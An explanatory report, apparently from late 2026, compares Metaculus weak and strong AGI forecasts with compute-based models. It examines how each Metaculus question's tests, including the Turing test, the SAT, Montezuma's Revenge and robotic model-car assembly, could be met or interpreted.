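# Metaculus AGI questions and transformative AI in compute-based forecasts: do different definitions explain the different dates?

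## What do Metaculus and compute-based models forecast, and how far apart are their dates?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. There is no agreed test for it, so forecasters have to pick a more definite event to predict. They have picked different events, and their dates have differed by decades.

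Metaculus is an online platform where volunteers forecast the answers to questions with written rules for settling them. For two of these questions, they forecast when an AI system will pass a fixed list of tests. Compute-based models estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that reaches some milestone, and in which year someone could afford that much. The best known is biological anchors, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra released in 2020. It gave a 50% chance that by about 2050 there would be "transformative AI", roughly software that could speed world economic growth tenfold. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of a "general" AI system by November 2030.

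The two dates are about twenty years apart, but they refer to different events, so someone could in principle accept both without contradiction.

### How a Metaculus date arises

Anyone can join Metaculus. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, participants submit predictions, the platform combines them into a consensus forecast, and a scoring system rewards accuracy, which gives people a reason to revise their predictions. Because the consensus includes everyone who has forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* distinguishes it from the forecasts of the platform's hand-picked professionals.

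Forecasters answer a Metaculus question about a date by spreading probability over possible dates. Their combined forecast is a curve of cumulative probability, and the community median is the date at which it reaches 50%. As of 22 February 2025, the curve for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) reached 25% on 10 October 2026, 50% on 4 April 2030 and 75% on 18 April 2038, with 1.7% left for dates after 2199. The 2030 date is therefore the median of a very wide and lopsided range, with three and a half years between the lower quartile and the median and eight years between the median and the upper quartile.

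Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when and how it resolves. These criteria matter more than the title. Forecasters are estimating when a system will meet the listed conditions, not when AI will be "general" in the everyday sense, although it is unclear how many of them have read the conditions closely.

Anthony (2020) posted the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on Metaculus on 18 January 2020. This report calls it the weak AGI question, which is resolved using four tests. The strong AGI question followed on 23 August 2020 with a harder list, including robotic assembly and a long adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to identify the AI through conversation while human participants try to prove they are human. Both titles include the phrase "devised, tested, and publicly announced",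 so a system that a company keeps secret would not count, nor would a capable system that nobody has put through the tests.

Neither question had resolved at the latest reading, taken some time between late July and late October 2026. The Metaculus listing marks resolved questions as such, and neither of these is marked. Their titles are identical to their 2025 titles.

### How a compute-based model produces a date

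Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. A compute-based model derives a date from this number in three steps.

1. Estimate the compute required. The modeller picks a milestone and asks how many operations it would take to train a system that reaches it. Cotra worked by analogy, from quantities such as the computation a human brain performs.
2. Estimate the compute available each year, from the price of computing and the amount that developers will be willing to spend on a single training run.
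3. Find the year in which the available compute catches up with the requirement.

As an example with invented round numbers, suppose the milestone would take $10^{32}$ operations with today's algorithms, and the largest training run today uses $10^{26}$. The shortfall is six orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). If cheaper chips and bigger budgets add 0.3 of an order of magnitude to the available compute each year, and better algorithms take 0.2 off the requirement, the shortfall shrinks by 0.5 a year and closes in twelve years. If the milestone needed a hundred times more compute, the date would be four years later.

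Nobody knows the compute requirement to anywhere near a factor of ten, so the modeller represents it with a probability distribution. The chance that the milestone has arrived by a given year is the share of the distribution at or below the compute available by that year. The model's median is the year when that share reaches one half. People compare it with a community median because the two are the same kind of number.

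In a simple model like this one, the definition of the milestone is used only in the first step. The model estimates the year in which someone could train the system and doesn't include testing or announcement, so a Metaculus date for the same capability should be somewhat later.

Newer models keep the same structure but change the first step. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses "effective compute", which is raw compute adjusted for better algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that their model originally set the requirement for an "Automated Coder" from time horizons, meaning the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. (An Automated Coder is AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing its human software engineers.) They came to consider this method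 weak because it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By August 2026 they preferred to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from that factor, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extrapolate until it reaches the level they would expect of an Automated Coder. This method is very different from comparisons with the brain, but it still estimates how much compute is enough.

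### The dates

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the Project's latest forecasts, which cover two kinds of AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters used their own judgement after looking at the compute-based model and several simpler extrapolations.

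| Event | Forecast by | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Biological anchors (Cotra) | 2020 | about 2050 |
| Transformative AI | Cotra, updated | 2022 | about 2040 |
| Weak AGI question | Metaculus | 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| Strong AGI question | Metaculus | 31 October 2022 | 2040 |
| Weak AGI question | Metaculus | 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 |
| Strong AGI question | Metaculus | 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 |
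| Weak AGI question | Metaculus | 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| Strong AGI question | Metaculus | 30 October 2025 | June 2033 |
| Weak AGI question | Metaculus | 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 |
| Strong AGI question | Metaculus | 20 June 2026 | February 2033 |
| Weak AGI question | Metaculus | July–October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |
| Strong AGI question | Metaculus | July–October 2026 | 8 November 2030 |
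| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | around the end of 2027 (35–65% before 2028) |

The gap between the crowd's dates and the models' dates depends heavily on which rows one compares. The 2020 model's date is about twenty years later than the newest crowd forecast for the strong AGI question. In 2022, Cotra had moved to about 2040, which was also the crowd's median for strong AGI. By late 2026 the order had reversed, and the AI Futures Project expected its milestones around three years before the crowd expected strong AGI.

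The agreement in 2022 doesn't show that the two events were equivalent, because two forecasters can give the same year for different events if the one who expects faster progress is forecasting the harder event.

The dates in the Metaculus rows also shift a good deal without any switch between questions. Between February and October 2025, the median for the strong AGI question moved more than three years later; in August, Metaculus reported it as July 2032. Within four months after 20 June 2026, it moved more than two years earlier.

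### What differs between a 2020 model and a 2026 crowd

The biological anchors forecast and the newest Metaculus reading differ in the event being forecast, the information forecasters had, who the forecasters were, and the method they used.

The difference people most often overlook is which event is being forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people may mean by a "timeline", including the development of a system with particular capabilities, some impact on the physical world, and the point at which humans drop out of AI research. The Metaculus questions are about capabilities, but they also require a public demonstration. Transformative AI is a capability too, but Cotra defined it by the economic growth it could bring. A Superhuman AI Researcher might exist inside a company for months before any outsider could confirm it.

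New information can change a forecast date quickly even when the event being forecast stays the same. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November all the forecasters in the group thought 2027 was likely. Lifland and colleagues say the largest influence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. From that report they inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a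 speed-up that large by November. The newest Metaculus reading is at least two weeks older than the November update, so even the last rows of the table may not reflect the same evidence. Biological anchors is six years older than the update. Cotra's own date moved ten years earlier in the first two of those years, though part of that shift may reflect a change in definition, since by 2022 Cotra had a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI in mind.

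Two people forecasting the same event from the same evidence may still disagree. Mowshowitz wrote eight days after the Project's update, using the same METR report, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. So a crowd of 1,900 volunteers and a single specialist might give different dates for the same event. Forecasters who agree on the pace of progress may also give different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can expect rapid gains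 on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and still have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks reveal much about human-level AI.

The November update isolates the effect of method unusually well, because the same people applied several methods to the same event using the same evidence. The AI Futures Model, restricted to trajectories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating the models' "research taste" gave July or September 2027, depending on how the group treated uncertainty in the parameters. Extending the trend in self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. Method alone therefore shifted the date by about sixteen months, which is small compared with twenty years but more than a third of the gap between the newest weak and strong AGI medians.

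A forecaster's judgement can also differ from their own model's output. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Lifland's personal median was about 1.5 years later than the model's for the Automated Coder and about 1.5 years earlier for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Lifland gave the earlier date because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. These adjustments put the two milestones about three years closer together than in the model, so the choice of method can change how much a definition seems to matter.

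### The definitional gap

The definitional gap is the part of the difference between two forecast dates that would remain if one person forecast both events using the same information.

The biological anchors forecast of 2050 is twenty years later than the newest strong AGI median of 2030. Estimating how much of that gap comes from definitions requires a forecast that Cotra did not make. Suppose Cotra had used the same reasoning in 2020 to date the strong AGI question, and the result was 2045. The difference in definitions would then account for five years, and new information, different forecasters and a different method would account for the remaining fifteen or so. The 2045 date is invented, and the five-year figure depends entirely on it. Another way to estimate the effect of definitions is to ask the 2026 crowd to date transformative AI on Cotra's definition, then subtract its strong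 AGI date. The two results might differ.

The gap between the dates for the two Metaculus questions is the closest thing in the table to a definitional gap, because the questions share a platform, a method and probably many forecasters. In October 2022 the gap was twelve years. Three years later it was five years and eight months, and at the newest reading it was three years and two months. Any figure for a definitional gap therefore needs to include the date of the forecasts it is based on.

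The gap between the two median dates is also not a forecast of the time between the events, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the difference. Forecasters have to estimate that time directly, as they do in another Metaculus question about the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In the latest reading, the median answer was 28.1 months, with quartiles at about 8 and 117.

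## What would settle the Metaculus weak AGI question, and which of its tests have been passed?

The weak AGI question resolves on the date when a single AI system can do four things. According to the question's text, a typical college-educated person could do all of them easily.

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest that no longer exists.
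2. Score 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working only from images of the exam pages.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

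The question was still open at the latest reading, although some people thought that only the game remained. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made that claim in a post on 14 February 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. OpenAI released these models over about five years, which matters because of another of the question's conditions.

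### One system has to do everything

The question requires a "single unified software system", which should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. According to the question's text, this requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs behind one interface, and isn't really meant to test introspection.

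Mollick's count therefore combines passes by different AI systems, and no single system on the list has three. GPT-3 could not process images, so it could not have attempted the SAT or the game. A 2026 model that handles text, images and computer controls might well pass everything the older models passed, but someone would have to test it to confirm that.

The rule is a weak guarantee of generality. In a forum discussion of the question, one commenter pointed out that a developer could further train an existing language model on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be one network with no separable parts, but it might be no better than before at anything else. The person arguing the other side conceded this but said nobody seemed to be doing it.

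The Metaculus question's title has also changed. A market on a play-money betting site, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, quotes the question under its older title, "Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known". Only the current title makes explicit that someone must test the system.

### The Turing test

Nobody ever won the Loebner silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the format of the finals up to 2018, which had four judges, four bots, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one bot and one human by instant message for 25 minutes, and a bot needed to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, then ended it. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as ambiguous in March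 2025. The weak AGI question can still be resolved without the contest because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but someone has to decide which tests qualify.

Metaculus moderators have partly decided how to read the Loebner criterion. Loebner judges had put Winograd schema questions to the bots, so the moderators treat it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. This is much harder to pass than a chat with a random member of the public, because an informed judge can look for a known weakness and keep testing it. In the GPT-4-era comments on *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one person noted that a judge could propose a board game over text, and that GPT-4 was bad at most of them. Another forum user suggested asking the model to break its developer's terms of service. A bot also has to hide what it does too well to pass as human. Steve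 Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku took the bronze medal in 2018, gave the example of a bot that knows the exact population of Norway.

The best evidence of a pass is an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego, first released in 2025. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes it as a version of Turing's original three-party test. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, an interrogator used a split screen to question two witnesses at once, knowing that one was a person and the other an AI, and after five minutes had to say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

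A short calculation shows what that rate would mean in a Loebner final. If a bot fools each of four judges independently with probability $p$, its chance of fooling at least two is

$$1-(1-p)^4-4p(1-p)^3.$$

At $p = 0.73$ the chance of winning is 94%. A bot exactly as convincing as a person would have $p = 0.5$ and win 11 times in 16, or 69%. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* mentions this oddity but does not work out the numbers. The Metaculus text also includes the word "reliably", and if that means winning nine finals out of ten, $p$ has to be about 0.68. Taken literally, the criterion requires a system that seems noticeably more human than its human competitor.

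GPT-4.5 would meet this threshold if its 73% held under Loebner conditions, but the figure would probably be lower. The interrogators were undergraduates and online workers, and they had five minutes, while a Loebner judge had 25. Jones and Bergen also ran a separate replication with 15-minute conversations, which partly addresses the difference in length. The study did overturn one expectation from 2023, when *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reported that even two minutes of questioning by an unpractised judge was typically enough to tell bot from human. Mollick said GPT-4.5 had passed a "weak Turing Test", which seems about right. It is still unclear whether one of the much stronger models of 2026 could pass as human for 25 minutes with judges who know how to expose a bot.

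### Winograd schemas and the SAT

A Winograd schema is a sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. Working this out is easy for anyone who can picture the situation. Under the Metaculus text, Winogrande, a large collection of such problems, is one acceptable version of the test, and so are comparable sets on which people score at least 90%.

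Mollick seems too generous in crediting GPT-3 with passing this test. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the small original set of schemas, but only about 78% on Winogrande, whose creators had filtered out items that a program could solve from word associations alone. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023, still short of the threshold. Google's ST-MoE had already scored 96% in 2022, after further training on Winogrande's own examples, but it could only read text, so its score doesn't count under the "unified" rule. Current general-purpose models would very likely score over 90%, but developers have mostly stopped reporting the number because the test is too easy to be interesting.

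The SAT threshold is lower than Mollick's count might suggest. The Metaculus text sets it at the 75th percentile, which was a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016, not at 75% performance as Blockchain.News describes it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700, around the 89th percentile. That result does not strictly meet the Metaculus rule, which calls for page images alone, because OpenAI gave GPT-4 the problems as text and added images only where a problem needed them. It would be surprising if a 2026 model failed because of that requirement.

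An earlier version of the criterion allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, though it accepted other maths problems if they were arguably distinct from SAT questions. A model trained on much of the web has presumably seen more than ten, and outsiders have no way to check. A later version drops the limit. With the limit in place, the question might never have been resolvable, whatever the models could do. Removing it can only have made the criterion easier to meet, so it should have moved the community median earlier, if anything.

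### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game in which the player explores an underground temple. AI researchers came to know it as one of the hardest Atari games because it gives points so rarely that a program learning from its score gets almost no feedback. Programs eventually got through it, but only with enormous amounts of practice. The Metaculus rule limits practice to 100 hours of play, or about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. In 2018, OpenAI had a program that sometimes found all 24 rooms after training on about two billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play.

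General-purpose models, by contrast, may have background knowledge such as what a key is for, but they are slow and often misinterpret what is on the screen. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a tester gave OpenAI's first computer-use agent, Operator, a homemade platform game meant to be about as complex as the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Operator got stuck on a ladder because it could not detect that it was moving upwards, and it won only after several hints. The tester concluded that Operator met the criterion as originally intended, but admitted that the real game's visual and motor demands were far beyond it. That reading is generous, because the rule specifies the real game and visual input.

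By 2026 the general models had become much better at games:

- Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, in about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).
- On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found in September.
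- That same month an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze got Astra to complete the 3D puzzle game Portal on its own.

Joey Krug's run, also in September 2026, is the one that bears directly on the fourth test. Krug had Astra play Montezuma's Revenge itself, with the game paused while the model reasoned. Even visiting all 24 rooms under those conditions might not satisfy the question's detailed resolution criteria.

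The Portal run shows how such an arrangement works. According to the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra模型自主通关3D解谜游戏《传送门》* (2026), a modified tool froze the game whenever Astra was thinking. Astra received a screenshot and information such as the character's position, then sent back a batch of inputs. The tool unfroze the game, carried out the inputs and froze it again. The run took 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571 at OpenAI's usual prices. The full recording lasts about 24 hours, and the edited video roughly two. CozyBlaze said people should not treat the run as a standardised benchmark.

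A run in which the game is paused while the model thinks might count, because the rule allows "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". Learning programs usually play emulated Atari games much faster than a person could, so the rule needs some way to convert their experience into hours, and the obvious one is to count frames of play. A pause adds no frames, so on this reading a model could think for a week and use only a few minutes of its allowance.

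The opposing argument is based on the phrases "real-time play" and "standard controls". A person at an Atari console has to jump a skull as it rolls, and the console has no pause button. Freezing the game removes the need to react and leaves mostly planning. The software that freezes the game can also help in other ways. If Krug's set-up had passed Astra the character's coordinates, as CozyBlaze's did, it would have broken the rule that the system play from "just visual inputs".

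The length of the session matters less, because a Montezuma's Revenge run about as long as the Portal run would fit inside 100 hours of either game time or clock time. It is also unclear what counts as "learn", since a large language model has probably read walkthroughs of a famous game from 1984. The criterion doesn't limit game guides the way it once limited SAT exams. A moderator could reasonably rule either way on the pausing. The question was still open at the latest reading, but that reading may be older than Krug's run, so it doesn't show that Metaculus rejected the run.

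### Do forecasters answer the written tests or the word "AGI"?

If forecasters were following the four tests, we would expect their median date to move closer as systems passed them, and for a while it did. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives a median of 2050 in early 2020, then one of October 2042, and about a year later one of January 2026. The Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when someone opened the play-money market on weak AGI.

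After that, the forecast date moved later, from late 2026 in a December 2024 reading to 2028 in early 2026, while the models improved enormously. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Mollick, citing Stefan Schubert, remarked that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. That slightly overstates the change, since the October 2022 median was also 2028. But the forecast was no earlier after more than three years of rapid progress, and that still needs explaining.

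One explanation is that many forecasters respond to the word "AGI" with only a vague idea of the tests. Their notion of AGI may grow more demanding as they get used to each new model, which would make their forecast dates later. The question's page offers a little support for this, because none of the five "key factors" it listed in October 2025 as possible influences on the forecast concerned the Loebner Prize, the SAT or Montezuma's Revenge. The two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan and what looks like a joke about an AI studying art in Vienna. The others were about the reliability of AI agents, delays in power and chip supply, and contracts for computing capacity. This is weak evidence, since three of the five had one vote or none, and people who care about the exact criteria may have argued about them in the 565 comments instead.

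*On the Loebner Silver Prize* supports the same conclusion. In May 2023 the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by July 2024, but according to the post, it was hard to imagine how a bot could win a Loebner silver medal by then. Forecasters might also have predicted a later date if they had thought carefully about 25-minute interrogations by experts.

Forum users have argued about how closely forecasters follow the question's exact wording, but have not settled it. One wondered what proportion had read the fine print. Another expected forecasters to put quite a bit of weight on the wording, and so disliked seeing people cite the date as a forecast of AGI in general. Neither had data. Some traders do read the rules. One bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements, although that market would resolve on the opinion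 of industry experts.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His belief has no bearing on how the Metaculus question resolves, which depends on specific tests.

The rival explanation is that forecasters do follow the tests and have noticed that nobody is running them. There is no prize for putting one system through all four. Someone would need to recruit informed judges for a contest that has ended, run a benchmark that developers have lost interest in, and publish the results. As early as the GPT-4 period, a commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible* guessed that most of the remaining uncertainty might be about when a company like OpenAI would find it worthwhile to run the tests.

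The Metaculus question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) has a 30-minute limit, far tighter than the 100 hours allowed in the weak AGI question. In November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026, about a year and a half before the weak AGI median at the time. So the people forecasting the game, at least, did not think it would delay weak AGI until late 2027. But there were only 62 of them, against about 1,700 on the weak AGI question, and an AI that can do nothing except play the game could satisfy their question.

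The timing of the medians also fits a shortage of testers. The weak AGI median was 22 months away on 28 January 2025, between 23 and 24 months away on 30 October 2025, and 24 months away on 20 June 2026. The wait would stay constant if somebody might run the tests at any time, with the same chance each year. If that chance is $\lambda$ per year, the median wait is $\ln 2/\lambda$, however long one has already waited. A two-year median corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.35$, or about a 29% chance that the question resolves in the next twelve months. Each month without a test then moves the median one month later, even if forecasters learn nothing new about AI.

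Three readings can't establish this, and people who always felt that AGI was about two years off would produce the same numbers. The strong AGI question helps somewhat to distinguish the explanations. Its median also moved later during 2025, so part of the weak question's drift that year was probably a general loss of confidence about AGI. But between October 2025 and June 2026, the strong median moved earlier by about four months while the weak one moved later by eight. A change of mood about AGI should have moved both in the same direction, whereas a longer wait for somebody to run the four tests could affect the weak question alone.

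At the newest reading, the weak median had moved earlier and was only ten to thirteen months away, which implies that the yearly rate in the constant-chance model had roughly doubled. September's game-playing results may have contributed, if the reading is recent enough to include them, but the strong median also moved earlier over the same period. If a system that could pass all four tests already exists, the only remaining steps are for someone to test it and for Metaculus to accept the result.

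## What would settle the Metaculus strong AGI question?

No known AI system meets the conditions of the strong AGI question, and the main obstacle is the physical task of building a detailed model car. As on the weak list, one unified system has to pass all four tests, but the strong tests only have to be possible for some humans, rather than easy for a typical graduate. Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* mirrors the Metaculus question and reproduces its conditions in full.

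| Test | What the system has to do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files | "Reliably", though one well-designed test is enough |
| Robotic assembly | Given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions, build a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent | One satisfactory build |
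| Question answering | Answer the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects | 90% on average across subjects; older versions add a floor of 75% in every subject |
| Programming | Solve the interview-level problems of APPS, a coding benchmark | 90%, with one attempt per problem |

Metaculus must have rewritten these conditions at least once since the question opened in August 2020. MMLU came out the following month and APPS in 2021, and the conditions include a "circa-2021" car kit. The earliest forecasters were therefore answering a different version of the question.

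Metaculus seems to have changed the list again. Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, still quoted the 75% floor in February 2025, but by 15 March 2026 the Metaculus page required only the 90% average. This made the test easier and probably fairer. Researchers who checked a sample of MMLU's virology questions in 2024 found errors in 57% of them, so a system that knew virology perfectly might still have missed the floor.

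### Resolution without a test

The question can resolve in three ways, and the earliest counts. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all four conditions, developers can make a "confident credible statement" that their existing system can meet them, or a three-person committee can decide by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses.

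A company could therefore settle the question with a sufficiently specific press release, without staging a two-hour Turing test. A general claim to have reached AGI, like the one from OpenAI's president, would not be enough, because it leaves open whether the system can assemble a model Ferrari. Somebody also has to judge whether a statement is credible, and the question's text gives no standard for that.

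The committee has even more freedom, since the text doesn't limit what evidence it may use. If a robot had built something plainly harder than the car, two members could conclude that it was able to build the car too.

Either route can settle the question without anyone running the tests, but the system must still be able to pass them, including the one that requires a robot.

A delayed verdict is less of a problem because the question resolves to the day the public first learns of the system and its capabilities. If a company described its system in June 2029 and the committee voted in 2031, the answer would be June 2029.

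### Benchmarks and conversation

The question-answering test is no longer an obstacle under the current wording. Ånestrand cited a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1 scored above 90% later in 2024. A leading model of 2026 could very likely do the same.

Progress on programming is harder to assess because developers seldom report APPS scores. The rules allow the model one program per problem, and that program must pass every test case. The latest score Ånestrand could find was 22%, for GPT-4. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 would exceed 50%, since it had scored 71.7% on another coding benchmark where GPT-4 scored about 22%. At the time, he considered programming and robotics the two conditions furthest from being met.

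Coding models have improved so much since then that the difficulty of interview problems is unlikely to stop a 2026 system, but faulty test cases might. If more than 10% of the problems have tests that reject correct programs, no system can reach 90% by writing correct programs. Ånestrand raised the possibility of errors in APPS but had no estimate of how common they are. If they are that common, the committee could still accept a system that the benchmark had wrongly failed.

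Nobody appears to have run a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio. The longest conversations in the UC San Diego experiments lasted fifteen minutes. Extra time helps the judge a great deal. If the judge has the same chance of exposing the AI in every five-minute stretch, that chance can be no higher than about 2.8% for the AI to have an even chance of surviving all 24 stretches in two hours.

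Images and audio also let the judge ask new kinds of questions. A judge could ask for a photograph of a spoon balanced on the participant's kettle, then another from the opposite side. An image generator might produce both, but it would have to keep the kitchen consistent for two hours.

The test's difficulty depends a lot on who runs it. The question's text doesn't specify how many judges there must be or what share of them the AI must fool, and it doesn't require judges to be experts on AI. They only need instructions to ask difficult questions that favour humans and to try to expose the machine. Metaculus administrators then decide whether the test was well designed. Current systems might pass a lenient version, but it is unclear whether they would pass with judges who know the systems' weaknesses.

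### Building the car

Current systems fall short most clearly on robotic assembly. The Metaculus text links to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells model kits in instalments. A builder has to follow many steps, most involving small parts and many involving screws.

In February 2026, robots were far from being able to do this. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the assembly of unfamiliar IKEA furniture in the lowest of five categories, "early research stage". The best example they found was a Berkeley robot that positioned one type of plank while a human drove all the screws. They ranked connecting the cables inside a PC case one category higher, but no robot had attempted the whole task. They considered the main bottleneck to be getting robots to handle new objects, places and tasks, since most demonstrations showed robots tuned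 for one job in one setting.

Their furniture task is stricter than the Metaculus test in some ways. The robot gets at most four times as long as an average person needs, and it must not have trained on that piece of furniture. Metaculus sets no time limit and doesn't explicitly forbid practising on the Ferrari. A memorised routine would probably still fail the Metaculus test, because the test requires "general robotic capabilities" and the robot has to work from instructions.

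By July, a robot had been tested on a task closer to assembling the Ferrari. In *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot assembled a toy vehicle, which takes about two minutes and includes driving in a roof screw. It completed 9 of 20 attempts. On a ten-stage kit that takes five minutes, it completed 2 of 10, and none of the three comparison systems ever finished. Most robot models act on what the cameras show at that moment, or on a very short history. This one retains information from several minutes of work, so it can tell similar-looking stages apart, and it tries again if it misses the screw.

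If the stages are equally hard and independent, completing two ten-stage builds in ten implies a success rate of $0.2^{1/10}$, or about 85%, per stage. If the Ferrari has a hundred such stages, the chance of finishing it is about one in ten million.

But one satisfactory build is enough, and the text does not limit the number of attempts. A patient team might accept a 1% chance of success per attempt, which requires a success rate of $0.01^{1/100}$, or about 95.5%, at each stage. The hundred stages are invented, and ten attempts are a tiny sample. A robot that notices and repairs its own mistakes would also do better than calculated. Still, improving from roughly 85% to the mid-nineties doesn't sound like decades of work.

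In November, NVIDIA released GR00T 2, a successor to the model underlying RoboTTT. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that it averaged 95% success across 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each, and 71% after one. With no demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once. Metaculus also requires only one success, though that is normally a weak standard. However, the tasks were not steps in assembling a model kit, and reliability can fall sharply in unfamiliar conditions. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a September report by the robot maker Figure that its humanoids had completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes that were new to them. Those trials consisted of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and did not involve assembly.

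The car test also involves reading instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained their robot on five to eight hours of robot data for each kit rather than on a manual. In a separate experiment, the robot reproduced an unfamiliar circuit in 6 of 10 attempts after watching one video of a person building it, which is closer to following instructions. *Manual2Skill* (2025) is closer still, because it works from a furniture manual. A vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) turns the manual's pictures into a graph of assembly steps, a second program estimates each part's position and orientation, and a third plans the robot arms' movements. *Fabrica*, a system from MIT, assembles objects from many parts without human demonstrations, but it starts from the exact geometry of the parts, so it would not meet the instructions condition either.

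General-purpose models have become much better at checking this kind of work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Astra finds the assembly error in a photo of IKEA furniture about 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model of November 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks the benchmark, considers Astra too slow to guide someone through an assembly in real time, but that hardly matters for a test without a time limit.

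The obvious design is therefore a general model that reads the instructions, directs a robot model and inspects the result. Docca describes tools that let AI agents run GR00T 2's skills in sequence and recover from errors. Whether the combination is a "single unified system" is debatable. GR00T 2 is a separate AI trained for manipulation, which looks like the kind of specialised part the rule is meant to exclude. But the text allows "appropriate actuators", and the general model could report its progress during assembly, as the rule requires. Metaculus would probably accept the combination, but a strict moderator could reject it.

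### The slowest test sets the date

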